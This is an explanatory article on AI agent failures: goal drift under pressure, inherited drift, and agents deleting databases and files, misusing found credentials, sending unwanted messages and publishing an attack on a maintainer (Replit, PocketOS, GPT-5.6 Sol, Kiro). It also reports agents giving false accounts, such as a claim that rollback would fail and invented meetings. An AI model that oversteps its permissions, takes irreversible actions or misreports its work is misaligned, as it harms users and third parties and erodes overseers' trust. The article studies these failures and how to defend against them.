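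All four models drifted under pressure when the system message merely stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. In the profit version, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, scoring above 0.9. A stronger system message, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative, nearly eliminated the drift. So some of the original drift may have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a real fund manager is supposed to listen to stakeholders.

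Ambiguity explains less of the drift in the subgoal test, which always used the strong wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, even without hostile messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measured drift in its purchases in 240 runs. It kept a few stocks it should have sold, but only in the hardest conditions, after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. All four models drifted more as the profit phase grew longer.

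The agents generally erred more by keeping old stocks than by buying wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost entirely in line with the restored goal but kept more and more of the stocks it had bought under the subgoal. GPT-4o mini changed more thoroughly. When asked its goal at the end of runs that combined the subgoal with outside pressure, it named something close to profit, the temporary goal, instead of its real one in a large majority of runs.

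### The pull of earlier actions

Arike and colleagues considered two main explanations for the drift: the system message had become too distant, or the model was continuing the behaviour in its history. To test distance, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell far below its earlier level in nearly every case. To test imitation, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence. Drift scores rose with the number of these sentences in the history.

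The second test is less conclusive than it seems, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without adopting any rival goal. The models that drifted most in the main experiment also tended to do worst on this test, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

A simpler task isolates the effect. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, process 400 records and number each one. It never miscounted in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Serval then secretly added ten to the number in one of the model's earlier replies, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. The input still began with instructions to count the records, but the model followed its own last answer instead. Counting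 is far simpler than managing money, and larger models might notice the error.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Arike and colleagues warned that their simulation was too easy a test to rank future models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with models released up to late 2025 and an even more explicit system message. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted under 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit for the environment. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift.

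The researchers next had each model take over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The new model received the original goal along with GPT-4o mini's 30 quarters of bad trades, and had ten quarters to correct them. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a harder version, in which GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 quarters on a subgoal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings, as Haiku had.

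An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system message to ask for lower emissions. Each call then contained the new instruction followed by a long record of the model seeking profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Claude mostly switched to lowering emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

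Menon and colleagues tested whether models that rank the system message above the user's messages resist drift best by having the user directly contradict the system message. Qwen3-235B sided with the system message more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user in this test but had switched goals without trouble in the earlier one. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's obedience in a short test how it will behave after a long session.

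The inherited drift under pressure came from a single GPT-4o mini session, which each model continued ten times, so another session might have been easier or harder to correct. The effect was weaker in a second simulation, in which the agent ordered patients in an emergency room. The agent was assigned to put insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

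### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an agent in a messier setting than trading simulations, which have two clear goals and a known right answer. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, named Claudius for the project, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic built the shop with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. Claudius's goal, set in the system message, was to make a profit. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office chat service. Its full history would not have fit in the context window, so it had tools for keeping notes.

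The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, gave away goods and, for a time, told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Of these mistakes, bringing back the discounts is the closest to losing track of a task. Claudius could have invented the account even in the first reply of a new chat.

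On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier and said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then made notes about a meeting with security that never took place, claiming that someone there had explained the affair as an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal.

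Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made Claudius too willing to grant discounts, and that many of its other mistakes came from poor tools and prompts. It says it does not know what triggered the identity episode. Each invention built on the one before, which would be consistent with earlier text influencing later output, but a single episode can't establish that. The shop's whole history also didn't fit in the context window, so missing information may have contributed.

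Anthropic described the second phase in December, again under the title *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, ran the shop with a customer database, reminders and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. But the models, tools and prompts changed in overlapping stages, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so the figures don't show how much any one measure helped.

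A second agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, was supposed to keep Claudius disciplined but did little good. It ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Each agent's output was the other's input, so nothing from outside interrupted them. Firmer prompts eventually stopped these exchanges.

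### Larger windows, notes and shorter sessions

A larger context window postpones compaction, but it doesn't reduce the influence of a long history on the agent, and it allows that history to grow. The agents that Xia and colleagues studied gave up with much of their context windows still empty, and the models Gamage studied broke their rules at a few tens of thousands of tokens.

Notes outside the window preserve information, but an agent has to look it up at the right moment and may not do so. In April 2026, for its next project, Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco and hire staff. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna wrote a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The handbook was in storage throughout, but for weeks Luna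 did not apply the policy. It did so only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). (The Star names the model as Claude Opus 4.8, Stan as Claude Sonnet 4.6.) Notes can also preserve mistakes, as Claudius's record of the imaginary security meeting did.

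A harness can avoid the lookup by putting the key fact in front of the model at every step. In Serval's experiment, an exact reminder of the last correct number repaired the altered count within two steps. When irrelevant text before each record disrupted the counting, the same kind of reminder prevented every error. But the reminder came from a program that already had the right answer, which a harness rarely has for a real task. Repeating more text isn't always better. When Serval repeated the full rules before every record, the model in every run began to mistake new records for old ones or miss repeated ones within 25 steps.

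Developers can shorten an agent's history by handing parts of the work to subagents, each of which starts with a nearly empty context window and returns only its result. In tests by Xia and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 on the hardest set of questions from 35% to 54%, though 30% of sessions then ran out of turns or space without an answer. With GLM-4.7, subagents worked less well than plain summaries. Every new session also needs some account of the old one. A summary may omit the user's rules, and the full history may carry the agent's drift from the task into the new session.

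Gamage suggests that developers restate prohibitions or end the session before compliance falls below half. For the ban on bullet points, that point is estimated at 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3, with a margin of error from 5 to about 17, and 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5. These estimates apply to one rule in one scripted conversation, so a developer would have to measure again for each model and each rule that matters.

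## Actions nobody asked for, from deletions to messages

An agent can also overreach in a short session, with no sign that it has lost an instruction or drifted from its goal. In many incidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent doing an ordinary task ran into something unexpected and took a drastic step that its user had not requested or allowed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety report for a new family of models, describes an incident inside the company in which a user authorised the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a larger server). The agent could not find the three names where it looked. Without asking, it picked three other machines, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost, and stopped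 after the user objected.

Many reported cases follow at least part of this sequence. The agent meets an obstacle or an odd result, such as a missing name. It makes an unchecked assumption about the system, in this case perhaps that the user meant the machines it could find. It then takes the shortest route to finishing the task, even if that destroys something, without stopping to ask. The agent loop does little to encourage questions, because asking ends the loop with the task unfinished, while a delete command lets it continue.

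### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for subscription software businesses, posted about the experiment on social media while it was under way. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the production system, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

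During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database. Fortune reports that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the event to 18 July and adds that the agent fabricated test results and data. According to press headlines collected in the entry, the agent invented about 4,000 users.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when database queries came back empty, and ignored the instruction to wait for human approval. By this account, the empty results triggered the deletion, but the agent's own explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

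The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. That was false, but it only delayed the recovery, and he restored the data manually. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. This kind of false statement can be worse than the deletion, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a copy that still exists.

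The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the agent and did not block its commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the platform. Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent building an app would not work on live data. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode that would let users discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. The separation and the planning mode both limit what the agent can access.

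Most of the details, including the repeated instructions and the agent's replies, come from Lemkin's posts. The deletion is better supported, because Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, and would have found that the agent was wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Masad's confirmation, unless Lemkin meant that the data was not permanently lost.

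### Files lost by mistake

An agent can destroy files without breaking any rule because it is wrong about what is on the disk. Also in July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly said it could not rename the folder it was working in, and sensibly suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there instead.

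Gupta reported that he permanently lost files when an agent tried to tidy them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which rests on his account alone, the command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Common move commands treat the name of a missing folder as a new name for the file. If several files are moved to the same missing folder one after another, each can overwrite the last until only one remains, which would explain the loss.

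Gupta had asked the agent to move the files, so unlike Lemkin's agent, it was doing what its user wanted. It was mistaken about a fact that it could have checked with one more tool call to list the folders. A careful programmer would have a script make the same check before it moved anything.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked a Claude agent to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a year of class notes, and had not restored them. The screenshot quoted in NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* shows that the agent had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, but hadn't corrected it.

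Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. The agent helped by reporting the loss and naming the missing files before he asked. Lemkin's agent had made recovery harder by giving him false information.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* treats the deletion as an accident, unlike an April 2026 case in which an agent deliberately deleted the database of the company PocketOS after running into an obstacle. That reading may be right, but it relies on the agent's own description. The only public account is Baude's posts on X, which do not show which command removed the files or which Claude model he was using. Tom's Hardware also mentions a developer who lost an entire profile folder while Claude was trying to back it up, an error the agent attributed to a typo.

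Gupta's and Baude's agents may have made similar-sized mistakes, but only Baude could get his files back. The damage in a published incident is therefore a poor measure of how badly the agent behaved.

### Unwanted messages

Agents that can send messages may bother or harm people who never agreed to deal with them. In January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up the agent OpenClaw to email him a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts, according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star.

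The story relies on Boyd's account and gives no technical cause, so it doesn't show that the model chose to send 500 messages. A bug in the harness that fed the agent's own messages back to it as new ones to answer, for example, could produce the same result. Boyd blamed the software, which he called "half-baked", and changed OpenClaw's code to reduce the risks. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Bloomberg that the project was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks of language models.

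The harness is a less likely explanation for what happened to Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a small change to make the library faster, and he rejected it. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners join the project.

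The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about Shambaugh. In the post, it accused him of gatekeeping and told him to "Judge the code, not the coder", according to Willison (2026). The agent later posted an apology but continued to submit code to other projects and blog about it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog.

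At first it was unclear whether a person had told the agent to write the attack. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator claims not to have asked for the post or read it before publication. The agent had instructions to find projects, write code and submit it on a schedule, and the operator mostly sent it short messages, such as "Respond how you want." Shambaugh believes the attack was unplanned. The evidence for this is the account of the operator, who is anonymous, has a reason to deny responsibility, and left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

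The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down and to "Push back when necessary." It also included a rule against being an "asshole", but nothing about seeking approval before publishing something about a real person. If the operator is telling the truth, the agent responded to a rejected contribution roughly as the file described.

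The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, a precaution many security guides recommend. This protected the operator's files but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish through its blog and GitHub account.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-5.6 Sol

Individual cases cannot show whether newer models overreach more than older ones, but the GPT-5.6 system card compares the model directly with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In one test, the agent must complete a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes and data, which the testers have deliberately put in its way. The test produces two scores, each with a best possible value of 1.

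| Model | Avoided overwriting the user's data | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of trials, Sol overwrote data in 17% of trials and GPT-5.5 in 12%. OpenAI describes Sol's score as slightly below its predecessor's. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, found it appreciably worse and called this a scary place to see a model go backwards. Sol equalled GPT-5.5 on the combined score only because, in trials where it left the user's data alone, it did the task correctly slightly more often, about 53% of the time against 50% for GPT-5.5.

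Some of the drop could come from a change in prompts, so Sol is not necessarily the more reckless model. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when those prompts are absent. The test is also designed to provoke mistakes, so 17% is not the rate users should expect in everyday work.

In a second comparison, closer to everyday work, OpenAI had both models continue the opening parts of real coding sessions by its own staff. Another model simulated the results of the tool calls so that nothing real could break. A monitor graded each continuation for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval.

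In the simulation, Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Level 3 includes disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services as well as deletions, so the increase doesn't measure deletions alone. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model, which makes it less likely that the simulation produced the difference. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low, and it never saw Sol reach level 4, which it reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

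Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 when a policy specified which actions needed the user's confirmation. In computer-use tests, it scored 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.93 on general confirmations, compared with 1.00 and 0.94 for GPT-5.5. The company's results therefore suggest that problems arise mainly with actions no policy has specified.

### Reports from users

OpenAI published the system card on 9 July 2026. Within days, users reported deletions like those it described. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a software developer, said it had deleted his entire production database and that no other model had ever done this to him. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes both posts from X.

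A third developer, Joey Kudish, said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory, where a user's personal files are stored. He restored them from backups, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Each of these three accounts is based on one user's posts.

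OpenAI did confirm the general problem. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. According to his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the deletions happen most often when Codex has full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model tries to set up a temporary folder by changing $HOME, the setting programs use to find the user's home directory, and then deletes the home directory by mistake.

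Sottiaux does not explain how the mix-up happens. One likely explanation is that the agent changes $HOME to point to a temporary folder, runs a test there and then deletes whatever $HOME points to. If the change applied only to the earlier command, $HOME has returned to its normal value by then, and the cleanup command deletes the user's real files. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says that the model clears the $HOME variable, but that would only erase the setting, while the damage comes from deleting the folder.

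This explanation fits Shumer's and Kudish's reports better than Lemos's, since a production database usually isn't in anyone's home directory. Sottiaux also called it the most common pattern, which leaves room for others. A handful of investigated reports is little help in estimating how often such deletions happen, because the number of sessions without one is unknown.

### Why agents take the drastic step

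Users and developers offer several explanations for such behaviour, some better supported than others. One is that people give vague instructions, which fits the matplotlib case, where the operator told the agent to push back and left the rest to it. OpenAI found a related tendency in Sol, which often interprets instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Nearly every request is too vague for such a model, because no user lists everything an agent must leave alone.

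Better wording may reduce overreach, but clear instructions did not prevent the other failures. Lemkin had repeatedly told his agent to change nothing, and the OpenAI employee had specified the virtual machines by name.

Another explanation is that agents fail to predict what their actions will do. The best evidence comes from technical failures. Gupta's agent acted on a wrong assumption about a folder, and the $HOME deletions followed from a wrong assumption about a setting. In both cases, an agent with the right information would have had no reason to run the destructive command.

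Ignorance does not explain all of these actions, however. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a normal task can destroy changes the user has already made. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, Sol described its planned deletions and reversals more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, so the deletions in those runs were not accidents. Sol may still not have known what the files were worth, since nothing on a folder shows that it holds the only copy of a year's work. But an agent that is unsure can look for a backup or ask the user, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why it goes ahead.

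OpenAI suspects that the rise in level 3 actions comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff commonly use and which let the model work on a problem for longer. It also found stronger effects when the system message emphasised persistence. In another of its examples, Sol was supposed to keep a data-processing job running, but the job could not read its files. Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation.

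Training is a plausible source of this eagerness. Developers train agents partly by rewarding completed tasks, so an agent that stops at an obstacle receives less reward than one that gets around it. OpenAI also says it trained GPT-5.6 for more autonomy. But Sol and GPT-5.5 differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one part of training. The observation about system messages is more direct because it concerns the same model under different instructions, though OpenAI gives no figures for it. Eagerness to finish a task also does not obviously explain Kudish's case, in which the agent tidied up after it had already finished.

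Developers cannot simply train agents to ask more often, because users also dislike needless questions. In another of OpenAI's tests, an unnecessary request for confirmation counts as a fault because the agent is avoiding a task it could already carry out. An agent has to tell needless questions from necessary ones, and Sol failed to do so when it could not find the three virtual machines.

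## Permissions wider than the task

GPT-5.6 Sol could remove the wrong virtual machines only because its credentials covered them as well as the three its user had named. A mistaken command has no effect unless the agent has permission to run it, so the damage from an error depends on how far the agent's access extends beyond its task.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, in an airline system like the one the paper describes, a reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings, while the staff boarding a flight can also print its passenger list.

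Their main reason was that the principle limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when nobody is attacking the system. The principle also makes misuse easier to trace, because fewer programs could have caused it.

Under another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless someone has explicitly granted it. If such a system makes a mistake, it usually refuses something it should allow, and people notice quickly because they can't do their work. A system that lists only what to forbid tends to fail by allowing too much, which can go unnoticed in normal use. An individual permission that is too wide is also easy to miss, because it doesn't produce the first-day error message that a too-narrow one would, and it causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

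Organisations had already granted many unnecessary permissions before they began using AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. In a security vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

### Open-ended tasks

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents because their tasks are open-ended. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps. An app has a fixed purpose, its developer chooses from a list of permissions, and an analyst can read its code to check whether it needs each one. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and that request can change from one minute to the next.

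In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires reading but not writing. The harness could clear the context and work out new permissions from scratch, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the harness instead adjusts the permissions mid-session, it does so while the context contains web page text that a stranger may have written.

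The access an agent needs can also change without a new request. If issue 745 turns out to depend on another issue, a good summary covers both, so the original permission is too narrow. Users who don't want to be interrupted for further permission give the agent access to everything at the start.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five decisions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which files, recipients or amounts the call may specify, how much data the call returns, and which permissions a subagent inherits. Some experimental systems now make such decisions at every step instead of once at the start. They must infer permissions from the user's wording, which can be ambiguous. Researchers also have no agreed way to weigh the attacks these systems stop against the legitimate actions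 they block.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's database, which was hosted by the cloud company Railway. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor, a commercial harness for programmers.

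Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a Railway access token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its work. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it also gave full control over the rest of the account, including the power to delete volumes, and he says Railway did not warn him when he created it. The token had always worked for domains, so daily use would not have revealed its extra permissions.

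The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete a volume. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not indicate whether it belonged to staging or production, but it was the production volume. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups were lost too, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Crane quotes this line from its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". His most recent other copy was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

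Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but that figure seems to come from Crane's post, where 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored the old backup, and his customers were working again with three months of records missing.

Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, three days after the deletion, according to a message from Crane reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in, which would mean that PocketOS spent most of the three days waiting for it to start.

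Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the account because part of it comes from the chatbot. The command is much firmer evidence because Railway also published it.

The agent's reply quoted a rule in its instructions against running destructive or irreversible git commands that the user had not requested. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule as quoted did not cover deleting a Railway volume, though a sensible reader would apply it even more strictly to databases.

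### Railway's account

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so users could change their minds, but the API, which Railway had built for scripts and other automated tools, deleted the volume immediately.

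Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions, and it now delays backup deletions too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that an agent "calls the next tool" when a human would hesitate before a bad command.

Abdelwahab and Crane disagree about whether Railway's access tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, and one project or even one environment within it, and a separate system for third-party apps. The PocketOS token had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

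By this list, Crane was wrong about environments but may have been right about operations. The ordinary tokens differ in which parts of an account they give access to, and Abdelwahab mentions none that can change domains but not delete volumes. PocketOS presumably needed the token to manage the web addresses of its live service, so a token limited to production would have covered that work but might also have let the agent delete the production volume.

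They also disagree about backups. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the website. He does not say which copy the recovered data came from. The difference hardly mattered to PocketOS that weekend, because it couldn't see or restore the backups itself and had to wait for Railway to act.

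Railway recommends that agents connect through a dedicated server instead, which gives them a fixed set of tools and short-lived access tokens for projects the user selects. This would remove the long-lived token from the disk. An agent could still misuse one of its tools, so Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that it can't go rogue there. The server also protects only customers who leave no other token where an agent can find it.

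### One mistaken command under four set-ups

Suppose a firm like PocketOS records 200 bookings a day, and an agent working on its staging system sends a delete command with the production volume's identifier. The same model makes the same mistake in each case, and only the firm's arrangements differ.

| Set-up | What the host does | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access token that can only change domains | Refuses the command | Nothing |
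| Access limited to staging | Refuses the command, because the volume belongs to production | Nothing |
| Full access, with deletion delayed by 48 hours | Takes the volume offline but keeps the data | Service until someone restores the volume |
| Full access, with no undo | Erases the volume at once | Every booking since the last separate backup |

Because the deletion can't be undone, the firm loses everything added since its last separate backup. If it copies its database to another provider every night, it loses at most a day's work, or 200 bookings. If the last separate copy is three months old, it loses about 18,000. A backup in the same volume doesn't help, because the command erases it along with the original.

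An agent with access only to staging can still damage staging. If the agent had named a staging volume, the host would have deleted it, and the firm would have had to rebuild its test data. That would have been a nuisance, but no customer bookings would have been lost.

The two narrow set-ups work only if the firm correctly predicts what the agent will need. If a command it needs for the task is refused, the agent may look for another way to finish, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. A narrow token gives no protection if a wider one is in a file next to it.

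Delayed deletion requires no such prediction, so it suits open-ended work. The agent can delete whatever it thinks necessary, and a person can reverse a mistake if somebody notices it before the delay ends. Customers would report a missing booking system within minutes, but an archive may go unopened for weeks. If an agent deletes an archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, before the staff return. An agent with full access might also shorten the delay or empty the recycle bin, so its permissions must exclude both.

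A delay on deletions does not cover email, so the firm has to either keep access narrow or hold each message before it goes out.

### Kiro and the "user error" argument

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether such events, including one involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro, are failures of AI. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment". A cloud cost tool was down for 13 hours.

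Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it here. A senior employee described two such outages in recent months as small "but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that it had received no customer inquiries, and that a manual change could have caused the same issue. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

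Amazon's statement describes the interruption as brief without giving a duration, and Amazon does not deny in it that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon says the claim that the second outage affected AWS is "entirely false". It had told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both accounts can be true if the second incident caused problems only inside the company.

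Amazon gave a similar answer when the press linked AI tools to outages on its shopping site in 2026. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The reporting does not establish whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassment.

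The user error argument explains much of what happened. With a narrower role, Kiro could not have deleted the environment, whatever it concluded, and the PocketOS agent would have received an error message if its token had covered only domains. Human engineers with excessive permissions also delete production systems by mistake, and the same remedies apply to them, namely narrower roles, a second reviewer, separate backups and an undo period. A company can introduce these without understanding why a model acts as it does, and both Amazon and Railway responded with such measures.

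But access determines only how much harm a bad decision can do. If p is the chance that an agent takes a destructive step during a task, and d is the damage its permissions allow, then:

expected loss per task = p × d

The user error argument is about d. It would be a complete explanation only if p were the same for an agent as for a person or an ordinary script. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither its statement nor the newspaper's report gives figures.

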